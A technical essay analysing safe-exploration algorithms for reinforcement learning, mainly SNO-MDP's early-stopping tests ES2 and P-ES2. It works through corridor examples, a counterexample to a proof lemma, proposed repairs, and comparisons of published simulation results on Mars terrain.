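This is a test of whether the certified set is invariant under π, meaning that an agent that starts anywhere in the set and follows π never leaves it. Invariance concerns infinitely many steps, but the agent only has to check one step from each certified state. If π takes every certified state to a certified state, the agent is still in the set after one step, therefore also after two, and so on forever. If π takes even one certified state outside the set, an agent that starts there leaves at once, so the set is not invariant.

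When the test passes, Y is invariant under π. Y is the set of next states that π chooses from states in the certified set. Since Y lies inside the certified set, the next states that π chooses from states in Y are also in Y. Wachi and Sui prove this as a lemma and use it in the second phase, where the agent may choose only next states in Y. It always has such a move, because it can follow π. In this phase the agent gives every state its highest plausible reward, so that it tries states whose reward is still uncertain.

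The published definition of Y uses "for all" where it should use "for some". Read literally, it includes a state s′ only if every certified state leads to s′. Suppose cells 1 to 4 are certified, and π sends cells 1, 2 and 3 to cell 2 but sends cell 4 to cell 5. No cell is the destination of all four, so Y would be empty. The empty set is a subset of the certified set, so the agent would stop even though π leaves the certified set from cell 4.

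Wachi and Sui's description of Y and their lemma both show that they mean the image of the certified set, as in the formula above. They describe Y in words as the states that the agent will visit at the next time step, and their lemma relies on Y being smaller when there are fewer starting states. That is true of an image, but under the literal reading fewer starting states mean fewer conditions to meet, so Y could only grow. Wachi's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Systems* (2021), repeats the definition unchanged.

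### The corridor with rewards

In the corridor example, suppose the agent has certified cells 1 to 4, γ is 0.9, and the agent receives a cell's reward each time it arrives or stays there. The lower reward bounds of cells 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The upper reward bounds of cells 5 and 6 are U and 0.2. All six cells are in the optimistic set.

Inside the certified set, the best plan is to go to cell 2 and stay. Staying there gives a reward of 0.8 at every step, which is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. From cell 4 the agent first passes through cell 3, so the plan is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4. The alternative is to move from cell 4 to cell 5 and stay, which is worth U / (1 − 0.9) = 10U. The reward in cell 6 is too small to affect the choice.

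The candidate policy therefore leaves from cell 4 if 10U is greater than 7.4, so the test passes only if U is at most 0.74. At exactly 0.74 the two plans tie, and the result depends on which one the program picks. The same comparison gives higher limits for the other cells, because the agent has to cross low-reward cells before it reaches cell 5.

| Agent starts in | Value of going to cell 2 and staying | Value of going to cell 5 and staying | Policy heads for cell 5 if U exceeds |
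|---|---|---|---|
| cell 4 | 7.4 | 10U | 0.74 |
| cell 3 | 8.0 | 0.2 + 9U | 0.87 |
| cell 2 | 8.0 | 0.38 + 8.1U | 0.94 |
| cell 1 | 8.0 | 1.14 + 7.29U | 0.94 |

With U = 0.7, the policy sends cells 1, 2 and 3 to cell 2 and sends cell 4 to cell 3. Y is {2, 3}, so the test passes and the agent stops exploring. From then on it chooses only between cells 2 and 3, although cells 1 and 4 are also certified. With U = 0.85, the policy sends cell 4 to cell 5 instead. Y is {2, 5}, so exploration continues.

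Further exploration can change the result in several ways. The agent may certify cell 5 as safe. Cell 5 then counts at its lowest plausible reward, and cell 6's reward is too low for the policy to go there, so the test passes. Safety readings may remove cell 5 from the optimistic set. Or U may fall below 0.74, because reward readings in cell 4 also narrow the interval of its neighbour.

More reward readings in cell 2 could also make the test pass. The limit on U is 0.02 + 0.9ℓ, where ℓ is the lower bound on the reward in that cell. At ℓ = 0.8 the limit is 0.74, so the test fails with U = 0.76. If a few more readings raise ℓ to 0.85, the limit becomes 0.785 and the test passes. SNO-MDP does not send the agent back for those readings, because it chooses each target from the expanders by the width of the safety interval, regardless of why the reward test failed.

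On a larger map, this separation can waste much effort. If the candidate policy leads to a single cell in the east but the widest expander lies in the west, the agent goes west. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) addresses this problem in environments where actions have random and initially unknown outcomes. Its algorithm, ASE, directs exploration towards the states that matter most for the task, and in experiments it needed significantly fewer samples than existing methods.

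### Every certified state or only the current one

With U = 0.85, the test fails only because of cell 4. An agent in cell 2 would stay there under the candidate policy for any U up to about 0.94, so it has no reason to enter cell 4 except to explore.

A less strict test would follow the candidate policy only from the agent's current cell. Since moves are deterministic, the path must leave the certified set or revisit a cell within as many moves as there are certified cells. If it revisits a cell, it repeats the same loop forever, and the cells on the path form an invariant set. An agent in cell 2 could stop at U = 0.85 under this test. This test passes whenever the test on every certified state passes, but the reverse does not hold.

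The advantage of the strict version is that its result doesn't depend on where the agent is. The policy it approves stays safe from any certified cell, so an operator who moves the rover from cell 2 to cell 4 doesn't have to rerun the test. During exploration, the two versions often agree because the agent is usually at the edge of the certified set, where it takes its measurements. For example, an agent in cell 4 heads for cell 5 under both versions.

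The gap between them also narrows as γ approaches 1. In the corridor, the strict test passes up to U = 0.2 + 0.6γ, while an agent in cell 2 stays put up to U = 0.2 + 0.6/γ². At γ = 0.99 the two limits are 0.79 and 0.81, because crossing two poor cells barely reduces the return of an agent with such a long horizon. At γ = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 2.6.

Neither version takes the cost of exploring into account. Suppose the agent is in cell 4 with U = 0.85, and it somehow knows that cell 5 is safe, pays 0.85 and needs n more readings in cell 4 before it can be certified. Each reading takes one step and earns 0.2. Waiting and then moving to cell 5 is worth

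2 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.9ⁿ · 8.5.

With one reading, the plan is worth 7.85, more than the 7.4 from going back to cell 2. With two readings, it is worth only 7.27. In the earlier run, cell 5 took 25 readings in cell 4, which would make the plan worth about 2.5. ES2 still continues because it compares where the agent could end up and ignores how long it takes to get there. With γ = 0.99, the plan would beat going back to cell 2 if it took up to eight readings.

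This is consistent with what Wachi and Sui set out to prove, because their near-optimality theorem applies to the policy only after the test passes and exploration ends. But ES2 can still explore for too long for an operator who counts every step.

### Where the optimistic set starts

The agent can consider states outside the safe set only if they belong to the optimistic set, so the test's reliability depends on what that set contains. Wachi and Sui build each optimistic set from the previous one, but neither their paper nor the dissertation specifies the initial set. Their public code would show which one the simulations used.

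If the optimistic set starts as the seed set, as the pessimistic one does, it grows by at most one move per iteration, which can cause problems. In the corridor, the first iteration adds cell 2 to the optimistic set and the second adds cell 3. By then the first reading has certified cell 2, but the auxiliary problem contains only cells 1 to 3 and omits cells 4 to 6.

Suppose cell 2 already has its lower reward bound of 0.8, cells 3 and 4 have upper bounds of 0.3, and cell 5 has an upper bound of 2. Within the three cells, staying in cell 2 is worth 8 and visiting cell 3 lowers the total, so the test passes and the agent stops with two certified cells. In the full corridor, walking from cell 2 to cell 5 and staying there would be worth 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.81 × 20 = 16.8, so the test should have failed.

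In a corridor of six cells, the risk of stopping too early passes quickly, because the optimistic set includes the last cell by the fifth iteration. The simulated Mars map had 40 × 30 squares, with opposite corners 68 moves apart, so the optimistic set could need 68 iterations to get from one corner to the other. An agent that finds a fairly good reward near its starting point might stop long before that. The near-optimality proof does not cover this case, because one step replaces the states that the agent can safely learn about with the optimistic set, which is valid only if the optimistic set contains all of those states.

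Starting the optimistic set with every state on the map removes the danger of a premature stop, but the return condition then excludes nothing. It requires a path back to the previous optimistic set, and if that set is the whole map, every state meets the condition, even a pit that the agent could enter but never climb out of. The agent will never certify the pit, so it will never measure the reward there, and the candidate policy may keep leading to the pit because the upper bound on that reward stays high. Exploration then continues until the ε rule ends it.

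A better remedy is to rebuild the optimistic set at each iteration, starting from the current pessimistic set and repeating the expansion until it adds no more states. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause's 2019 algorithm already repeats the expansion this way. In the corridor, the optimistic set would then contain all six cells from the first iteration, and on other maps the return condition would still exclude the pit.

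### Weighing each move by the chance that it is safe

ES2 treats every state in the optimistic set as though it will prove safe. A state with a 1% chance of being safe can therefore delay the decision to stop exploring if its plausible reward is high. Wachi and Sui propose a practical variant, P-ES2, which accounts for the probability that each state is safe. P-ES2 lacks the near-optimality guarantee of ES2, but in their simulations it led to good rewards sooner.

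The Gaussian process for safety supplies the probability. It describes g(s) by a normal distribution with mean μ_g(s) and standard deviation σ_g(s), so the probability that s meets the threshold is

p(s) = Φ( (μ_g(s) − h) / σ_g(s) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. A state whose mean lies exactly at the threshold has p = 0.5, and one whose mean is two standard deviations above it has p = 0.977.

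P-ES2 adds an imaginary state z to the auxiliary problem. A move towards s′ succeeds with probability p(s′) and otherwise ends in z, where the reward is zero and from which no action leads out. The value equation becomes

V(s) = max over s′ of p(s′) · [ r′(s′) + γ · V(s′) ].

The rest is the same as in ES2. The agent finds the best policy, collects the next states that policy picks from every certified state, and stops if they are all certified.

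In the corridor, take U = 0.85 and let p be the probability that cell 5 is safe. Set the probabilities of the certified cells to 1, which is nearly exact here: after one reading in cell 2 with noise of 0.5, an estimate of 1.8 is 3.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Going back from cell 4 to cell 2 is still worth 7.4. The value W of moving to cell 5 and staying there satisfies W = p · (0.85 + 0.9W), so

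W = 0.85p / (1 − 0.9p).

This exceeds 7.4 only if p is greater than 7.4 / 7.51, or about 0.985. ES2 continues at U = 0.85, as shown above, but P-ES2 stops unless the agent is more than 98.5% sure that cell 5 is safe.

The limit is so high because the equation multiplies by the probability p at every step, even when the agent stays where it is. After k steps in cell 5, it has multiplied the reward by p^k, so the agent in effect plans with a discount factor of 0.9p instead of 0.9. P-ES2 thus counts the risk that cell 5 is unsafe again at each step, even though g(5) is fixed and staying in a cell that was safe on arrival adds no new risk.

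The table compares this with a calculation that applies the probability only once, on entry to cell 5. The value to beat is 7.4.

| Chance that cell 5 is safe | Value of moving there and staying, p applied at every step | The same, p applied on entry only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.95 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| 0.90 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

If the agent applied p only once, it would continue exploring whenever p was above 0.87. The difference grows with the planning horizon. At γ = 0.99, going back to cell 2 is worth 79.4. P-ES2 then continues only if p is above 0.9993, whereas applying p only once would lower that threshold to 0.934.

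Even a single application would be harsh, because the imaginary agent that finds cell 5 unsafe earns nothing in z from then on. The real agent never enters a cell it hasn't certified. If cell 5 turns out to be unsafe, it goes back to cell 2 and still earns 7.4 from there, so it loses only the time it spent measuring. P-ES2 does not calculate that time either. Its harshness may still help the agent, since it makes the agent give up on cells that would have taken too many readings to certify.

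With the settings Wachi and Sui used in their simulations, an agent that certified states directly from their own intervals would never continue exploring for the sake of cell 5. They set β to 2, so this agent certifies a reachable cell once its mean is √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations above the threshold, where p is only 0.92. p reaches 0.985 only when the mean is almost 2.2 standard deviations above the threshold, and by then the agent would already have certified cell 5. An agent that uses the Lipschitz rule can still meet the condition, because that rule may leave a cell uncertified however favourable the cell's own estimate is.

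P-ES2 doesn't always stop before ES2, because the agent also applies the safety probabilities to certified cells. If cell 2 has p = 0.95, staying there is worth 0.76 / 0.145 = 5.2 instead of 8, and going back to it from cell 4 is worth 4.9 instead of 7.4. At U = 0.7, ES2 stops, but P-ES2 would then continue if cell 5 were safe with a probability above about 0.96. Setting p to 1 for every certified cell would prevent this, and is reasonable because the agent has already accepted those cells as safe enough to enter.

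The repeated factor is harder to remove. To apply the probability only on the first visit, the auxiliary problem's state would have to include the set of uncertified cells the policy has already entered, and with n uncertified cells there are up to 2ⁿ such sets. An approximation that takes little computation is to apply p only when the policy moves to a different cell. This gives the limit of 0.87 in the corridor, because the policy settles in cell 5. However, it would still count the same risk on every trip if a policy went back and forth between two uncertified cells.

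## How good the policy is after an early stop

Once the ES2 test passes, the agent stops enlarging the certified set and looks for the best policy inside it. Wachi and Sui claim in their conference slides that ES2 "maintains the theoretical guarantees on near-optimality", but their proof has a gap that matters in the corridor example. In the second phase, the agent can choose only among the next states in Y, which may not include the best certified cell. If the agent plans over the whole certified set instead, the guarantee can be repaired in the corridor, and a weaker version holds elsewhere. Early stopping raised the reward considerably in simulations from 2020. A comparison from 2026 is much less favourable, though hard to interpret.

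### The theorem

Let T be the time step at which the test first passes, and let π be the policy that the agent follows afterwards. According to Theorem 3 of Wachi and Sui, with high probability and at all but T time steps,

V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − (R_max·Δ + Σ) / (1 − γ), where Σ = ½ · √(C·α·Γ / T).

V*(s) is the best value an agent can achieve over the states it can safely learn about at tolerance ε. R_max is the highest possible reward, and Δ is the probability that the safety intervals fail. Under the root, α sets the width of the reward intervals, Γ is the most information about the reward that T readings can provide, and C depends on the reward noise. These three symbols have the same meaning as in the time bound for safety exploration, but here they refer to the reward.

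The margin has two parts. The first covers failure of the safety intervals, which has probability at most Δ. If they fail, the agent may leave Y and lose all the reward it could have earned, at most R_max / (1 − γ). The second covers error in the reward estimates. Σ is meant to limit this error at each step, and dividing by 1 − γ adds it up over time.

The theorem for full exploration has the same form, with the later time t* in place of T. Since Σ shrinks roughly as 1/√T, stopping earlier generally makes the margin larger. Suppose the reward noise is 0.5, the prior variance is 1, α = 3, γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1. The agent could take all its readings in one cell, so Γ is at least ½·ln(1 + 4T). The reward part of the margin is then at least 5.9 after 25 steps, 3.3 after 100 and 1.9 after 400. No policy can earn more than 10, so after 25 steps the theorem would still hold if the agent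 lost more than half of the maximum.

Both theorems also understate the possible reward error by a factor of two. The agent plans with the upper bound μ_r + √α·σ_r, while the true reward may be as low as μ_r − √α·σ_r. The agent can therefore overestimate the reward by up to 2√α·σ_r, but the proofs allow for only √α·σ_r. Murali and colleagues include the factor of two in their own proof.

The other difficulty is that Σ bounds the uncertainty of every state only if the agent always measures the most uncertain one. In SNO-MDP the agent chooses its targets by safety width, so it may rarely measure the reward of some certified cells. Suppose it takes 399 reward readings in cell 4 and one in cell 2, and readings in one cell give no information about the others. With the figures above, Σ is about 0.4 after these 400 readings, but the interval for cell 2 still extends almost 0.8 on either side of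 the estimate. An agent can avoid both errors by using the reward widths it has computed instead of Σ.

### Where the proof fails

The proof relies on the agent's optimism in the second phase. With u_r for the upper reward bounds, the value that the agent expects from state s is

J_Y(s) = max over s′ in Y of [ u_r(s′) + γ·J_Y(s′) ].

Lemma 8 in the paper is the claim that J_Y(s) is at least V*(s) for every certified state s. If it holds, the agent falls short of V* by at most the amount it overestimates its own rewards, and the theorem follows. The proof can apply the same one-step comparison repeatedly because Y is invariant (Lemma 7).

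The corresponding inequality is easy to prove after full exploration, because the certified set then contains every state that counts towards V*. The agent therefore maximizes over at least as many states, with rewards at least as high. After an early stop, the certified set may lack some of those states, and Y may be even smaller.

The proof of Lemma 8 writes V*(s) as a maximum over next states in the optimistic set, then replaces that set with Y, citing the definition of Y. This leaves the maximum unchanged only if Y contains a truly best next state. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because Y holds the choices of the candidate policy, which is optimal for the auxiliary rewards r′ and not for the true ones. If Y contains no such state, the replacement lowers the maximum and the proof underestimates V*.

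The corridor is a counterexample. As before, the agent has certified cells 1 to 4, γ is 0.9, and the upper bounds on reward in cells 5 and 6 are 0.7 and 0.2.

| Cell | Lower reward bound | Upper reward bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The candidate policy uses the lower bounds of certified cells, so it counts cell 1 as 0.1 and heads for cell 2. Y is {2, 3} and the test passes. From cell 2, the best plan within Y is to stay there, which yields 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. The best safe policy moves to cell 1 and stays there, which yields 1.0 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. So J_Y is smaller than V* at cell 2, and the lemma is false as stated.

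Every interval in the table contains its true value, so the failure is a case that the "with high probability" guarantee is meant to cover. The wide interval for cell 1 is also plausible, because the cell stops being an expander early and the agent then has no reason to return to measure its reward.

The agent in cell 2 earns 8.5, which is 1.5 less than the best policy earns. It cannot correct this mistake later because it may not enter cell 1, which is not in Y. After an early stop, the theorem's margin is wide enough to cover the loss, so its inequality still holds even though the proof fails. But the margin shrinks with the total number of steps, regardless of where the agent takes them. If the agent took 10,000 steps in the other cells before stopping and learned nothing there about cell 1, the reward part of the margin would be about 1.0 with α = 3. With a small Δ, the loss of 1.5 would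 then exceed the margin, and the theorem itself would fail.

### Planning over the whole certified set

A simple remedy is to let the agent choose next states from the whole certified set in the second phase. When the agent is in cell 2, its plan then accounts for the fact that cell 1 might give a reward of 1.1 per step, which would be worth 11. It moves there, learns that the reward is about 1.0 and stays. If the reward were 0.5, cell 1's upper bound would fall below cell 2's after some readings, and the agent would go back, having lost a little reward. The change doesn't affect safety, since the agent still enters only certified cells. Wachi and Sui's algorithm already plans this way when it runs without ES2.

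The published proof does not bound how much the agent can lose by never entering the cells it has not certified, but a bound can be derived from the test in three steps. Assume that all reward intervals contain the true values and that the best safe policy π* never leaves the optimistic set. Let π now be the candidate policy that passed the test, and let w be the largest width of any reward interval in the certified set.

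1. Outside the certified set, r′ is at least the true reward. Inside, it is lower than the true reward by at most w. Under the rewards r′, π* is therefore worth at least V*(s) − w / (1 − γ).
2. The candidate policy is optimal for r′, so under these rewards it is worth at least as much as π*.
3. The candidate policy never leaves the certified set, where r′ is at most the true reward. Its true value is therefore at least its value under r′.

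Together these steps give, for every certified state s,

V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − w / (1 − γ).

The bound applies only if the optimistic set contains π*, so it gives no guarantee for an agent whose optimistic set starts from the seed set and has not yet grown across the map.

In the table above, w is 1.0 because of cell 1, and the bound allows a loss of 10, which is no guarantee. If the interval for cell 1 were as narrow as the others, w would be 0.1 and the candidate policy could lose at most 1. An agent that will stop early therefore benefits from measuring the rewards of the cells it has already certified.

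The agent can also get a tighter limit on the loss by re-solving the planning problem with upper reward bounds everywhere in the optimistic set. From cell 2 this gives 11, and no safe policy can earn more. By the lower bounds, the candidate policy earns at least 8, so it loses at most 3. The true loss is 1.5. This limit is never larger than w / (1 − γ), because raising the in-set rewards from their lower to their upper bounds adds at most w per step.

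### When the best policy leaves for good

For an agent that plans over the whole certified set, the term w / (1 − γ) often disappears. Suppose π* leaves the certified set once and never returns, and let e be the last certified cell on its path. After e, π* visits only uncertified cells, where r′ is at least the true reward. Step 1 of the derivation then holds at e without subtracting anything, so the candidate policy is worth at least as much as π* from e.

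An agent could thus follow π* as far as e, then switch to the candidate policy, and stay in the certified set without losing any value. So the best policy inside the set is at least as good as π*, and an agent that plans over the set with upper reward bounds expects a value of at least V*. Lemma 8 was supposed to provide this inequality.

The condition always holds in the corridor. The agent can stay in any cell, so some best policy walks to one cell and stays there, and no path to a better cell leaves the certified set and then re-enters it. The argument also depends on the strict version of the test, which checks every certified cell, including e. If the agent checked only the path from its current cell, the candidate policy might leave the certified set from e.

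The width does matter when the best policy keeps crossing the boundary. In a different corridor, cells A to E lie in a row and the agent must move at every step. Cell A is safe but not yet certified, and its reward is 1, which is also its upper bound. Cell B is certified and also has a reward of 1, but its reward interval runs from 0 to 1. The other rewards are known exactly and are 0 for C and 0.6 each for D and E.

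With γ = 0.9, going back and forth between A and B is worth 10 to an agent in B. The auxiliary rewards count B as 0, which reduces the loop's value to 5.3. Walking through C to D and E is worth 5.4, so the candidate policy goes there and the test passes. Even if the agent later learns that B gives a reward of 1, it can get no more than 5.4 starting from B without entering A, so the early stop loses it 4.6. The bound w / (1 − γ) on this loss is 10, but counting the width w only at the steps on which the loop enters B lowers the bound to 4.7, just above the actual loss.

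P-ES2 has no bound of this kind, because it multiplies the value of uncertified cells by the probability that they are safe. Suppose cell 5 in the original corridor has a reward of up to 2 and an 80% chance of being safe. P-ES2 computes the value of moving there from cell 4 as 0.8 × 2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 5.7. This is less than the 7.4 from going back to cell 2, so it stops exploring. If cell 5 is safe and its reward is 2, a policy that stays there has a value of 20, and the agent in cell 4 loses 12.6 by stopping. The loss would be the same even if the agent's reward estimates for the certified set were exact.

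### How later papers handle the problem

The official proceedings page for the 2020 paper lists no erratum. Later algorithms avoid Lemma 8 by choosing from the whole certified set. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) studies robots whose sensors record features of nearby states. The robots use these features to predict rewards and safety before they move. The paper's agent picks its next state from the pessimistic safe set and assumes high rewards where it is uncertain.

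This agent often got stuck in a state with poor rewards, so Wachi and colleagues added a procedure that sends it to explore safety when necessary. Its problem differed from the one in the corridor, where a good cell is certified and the agent may not use it. An agent that plans over the whole certified set still needs a sound test for when to stop enlarging that set, because such planning does not help if the set is too small.

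In the proof for CoLSAFE-MDP, Murali and colleagues also plan over the whole certified set. They cite the easier lemma for full exploration, which requires the certified set to contain every state that counts towards V*. They do not show that their stopping rule achieves this, but the argument for SafeMDP also applies here. When every certified interval is at most 2β̄ wide, each lower bound is within 2β̄ of the true value. If the agent also repeats the expansion until the set stops growing, it has certified everything it could safely learn about at tolerance 2β̄.

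V* in the theorem should therefore mean the best value over those states. This is a real restriction on the Mars terrain used for testing, where g is minus the tangent of the slope, the limit is 29°, L is 0.08 and β̄ must exceed 0.08. The agent is certain to certify a cell's neighbour only if the cell's own slope is below about 17°. It may well certify more cells, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

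### The 2020 simulations

Wachi and Sui tested their algorithms in two simulated environments. The first was a 20 × 20 grid with randomly generated reward and safety functions, in which the agent could stay or move in four directions. It observed both functions in its own cell and in the neighbouring cells. The discount factor γ was 0.99. They compared SNO-MDP with SafeMDP, with SafeExpOpt-MDP (an earlier method by Wachi, Sui and two others, in which the agent pursues safety and reward at the same time) and with an agent that knew both functions from the start.

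Measured by average reward over the previous 50 steps, SNO-MDP with ES2 reached the optimal reward after it switched to the second phase, and with P-ES2 it reached it sooner. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck in a local optimum because it had not enlarged the safe set enough. None of the methods took an unsafe action.

The restriction to Y thus did no visible harm in these runs. One likely reason is that the agent also observed neighbouring cells. An agent that settled in cell 2 of the corridor would keep receiving reward readings from cell 1 and would soon learn that cell 1 has the higher reward. If it received these readings before the stop, the candidate policy would already lead to cell 1.

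For the second environment, Wachi and Sui used a region of 40 × 30 squares from an elevation model of Mars, built from images by the HiRISE camera on a NASA orbiter. They treated any slope steeper than 25° as unsafe and set γ to 0.9. The rover predicted elevations with a Gaussian process, assuming measurement noise of 7.5 cm, and collected a smooth, randomly generated reward. The table gives the total reward over the episode as a share of what the agent with full knowledge earned.

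| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |
| Both functions known in advance | 1.00 | 0 |

Comparing 0.78 with 0.49 nearly isolates the effect of stopping early, since the two versions differ only in ES2 and its planning set. But these totals include the exploration phase, so they mostly reflect how soon the agent began to pursue reward. If each agent earned nothing while exploring and the full amount afterwards, ES2 would have explored for 22% of the episode and the version without early stopping for 51%. In an episode twice as long, the same agents would score 0.89 and about 0.75. Totals over the episode therefore can't test the theorem, which is about the policy after the stop.

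The results give one number for each method and no measure of variation between runs. The advantage of ES2 over the version without it is large enough to be convincing on this terrain, but the difference of 0.03 between P-ES2 and ES2 may well be due to chance.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a larger test based on the original code, with 100 randomly generated 20 × 20 grids. SNO-MDP had no violations when the safety threshold was fixed, but it violated the constraint in 87 grids when the threshold changed over time, which it isn't designed to handle. The paper reports rewards only relative to SNO-MDP's and does not state whether early stopping was switched on, so we can learn little from these runs about how good the policy is after an early stop.

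### The comparison with CoLSAFE-MDP

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP using ES2. On a 20 × 20 grid with random rewards and safety values, neither method violated the constraint, and both found about the same best reward. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations but much less computing time. Its running time barely rose between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply because of the time Gaussian-process inference takes.

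The results on Mars terrain differed far more.

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward while exploring | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

The reported count of 1,979 states certified by CoLSAFE-MDP cannot be right for the terrain that the paper describes. A 40 × 40 grid has 1,600 cells, and one-sixth of them are unsafe, so no method could correctly certify more than about 1,330. The actual grid may have been larger. A 50 × 50 grid with the same share of unsafe cells would have about 2,080 safe ones, but the paper mentions no such grid. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states is unreliable.

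ES2 is meant to stop before the agent has certified everything, so certifying fewer states would not be a fault in any case. The low reward is more troubling, because the baseline earned hardly more after the stop than it had while exploring, although the other agent found a policy that earned 0.981 per step. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can earn 0.567 per step where it is should make up to 55 moves to reach a cell with a reward of 0.981, even if it earns nothing on the way. If such a cell was in the optimistic set, its upper reward bound was at least 0.981, and the candidate policy should normally have headed for it.

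Several things could explain why the agent stopped anyway. Its optimistic set may have been too small at the time, or the reward intervals may have missed the true values. The ε rule or an iteration limit may have ended exploration first. The agent may also have certified a good cell but been unable to use it because the cell was outside Y. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

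Murali and colleagues also changed the baseline's settings, and write that they could not reproduce the 2020 results with the published values. They raised β from 2 to 4.1 and reduced the safety function's length scale to 1 from the 2 that Wachi and Sui had used on the synthetic grid. Both changes tend to slow the growth of the certified set, because a larger β widens the intervals and a shorter length scale means each reading gives less information about other cells. Some of the difference in certified states may therefore come from these settings.

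The computing times also need careful interpretation. Exploration ran almost 14 times as fast with CoLSAFE-MDP, but the two phases together ran only 2.4 times as fast. These times exclude the time a real rover would spend driving across the terrain on each iteration, and CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations on the synthetic grid. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses samples less efficiently.

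Above all, the two methods differ in estimator, stopping rule and planning set at once. Measuring the effect of the stopping rule would require running both rules with the same estimator, settings and planning set. The 2020 runs with and without ES2 come closer to this than the 2026 comparison, but they also differ in both stopping rule and planning set.

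## Stopping by comparing values or by reaching a goal

ES2 continues exploring whenever the candidate policy leaves the certified set, however small the possible gain. An agent can also calculate this gain by comparing the best value it could earn if the uncertified states proved safe with the best value it can earn inside the certified set. Alternatively, the designer can let another algorithm choose where the agent should go, so that the agent learns only as much about safety as each request requires.

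### The value gap in SafeExpOpt-MDP

Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, proposed to explore an unvisited state if visiting it would significantly improve the agent's knowledge of the reward it can achieve. Their algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, solves one planning problem on the optimistic safe set and another on the pessimistic one. If V⁺(s) and V⁻(s) are the best values in the two problems, the quantity that steers the agent is

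V⁺(s) − V⁻(s).

In Wachi and colleagues' conference slides, the agent explores safety when this difference is large and focuses on reward when it is small.

For example, suppose the agent in the corridor has certified cells 1 to 4, γ is 0.9, and the agent estimates the rewards of cells 1 to 5 as 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. From cell 4, moving to cell 5 and staying there has a value of 10, and the best certified plan has a value of 7.4, so the gap is 2.6. From cell 2, the two values are 8.48 and 8, so the gap is only 0.48.

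The agent uses the difference to divide its effort between safety and reward, but a small difference does not end exploration permanently, because new reward readings can increase it again. Wachi and Sui write that the method ensures safety but does not guarantee a final policy with near-optimal reward, and Turchetta and colleagues point out that it doesn't actively learn about the safety constraint.

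This helps explain why SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck in a local optimum in the 2020 simulations, and why it earned only 59% of the full-knowledge reward on Mars terrain. Discounting could be one cause. An agent that has settled in cell 2 computes a gap of 6% of its current value, so it concentrates on reward and never reaches cell 4, where the gap would be 35%. But this effect is weak when the horizon is long. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor on the synthetic grid, the gap from cell 2 is 23%.

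A more likely cause in those runs is that the agent evaluates one visit at a time. In the earlier run, certifying cell 5 took 25 readings in cell 4. The first 24 did not change the certified set, so none of them raised V⁻. If the agent credits each visit only with its immediate effect, it has no reason to take those 24 readings and never reaches the 25th.

### Turning the gap into a stopping test

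A designer can make the gap into a formal stopping test by using the upper reward bounds in both planning problems. Let V_all(s) be the best value on the optimistic set under these rewards, and V_cert(s) the best value on the certified set. The agent stops exploring safety when

V_all(s) − V_cert(s) ≤ η,

where η is the loss that the designer accepts. If the reward intervals are correct and the optimistic set contains the best safe policy, V_all(s) is at least V*(s), so V_cert(s) is at least V*(s) − η. An agent that plans over the whole certified set then earns at least

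V*(s) − η − w / (1 − γ)

from its current state, where w is the width of the widest reward interval in the certified set. With η = 0, the test supplies the inequality that the proof for ES2 needed and did not have.

Both values should be computed with upper bounds on the reward. In the counterexample to that proof, the upper bounds were 1.1 for cell 1, 0.9 for cell 2 and 0.7 for cell 5. From cell 2, both values are 11, because the best plan under either is to go to cell 1. The gap is zero, so the agent stops exploring and tries cell 1, which ES2 had excluded. With lower bounds for the certified cells, V_cert would be 8 and the gap would be 3. This gap comes entirely from the uncertain reward in cell 1, so safety exploration could not remove it.

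Like the original rule, the test has the weakness that its result depends on where the agent is. It also requires solving two planning problems at every update, which takes a lot of computation. In a comparison on Mars terrain, Turchetta and colleagues found that SafeExpOpt-MDP took about five times as much computing time per iteration as SafeMDP.

### Exploring only on request: GoOSE

Their own 2019 method, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), leaves rewards to a separate algorithm called the oracle. The oracle can be any method for choosing promising states, even one that ignores safety. GoOSE determines whether the agent can safely visit the state the oracle proposes. One round goes as follows.

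1. The oracle proposes a state x* from the optimistic safe set.
2. If x* is in the pessimistic safe set, the agent goes there and measures the reward. The oracle receives the result, and the round ends.
3. Otherwise the agent lists the certified states whose safety intervals are wider than ε.
4. It ranks the uncertified states in the optimistic set, for example by the length of the shortest path from each one to x*.
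5. It picks the highest-ranked state that a listed state might help certify. Among the listed states that might do so, it measures the one with the widest interval.
6. It updates both sets. If x* is now certified, it returns to step 2. If x* has left the optimistic set, it discards x* and asks the oracle for another proposal. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

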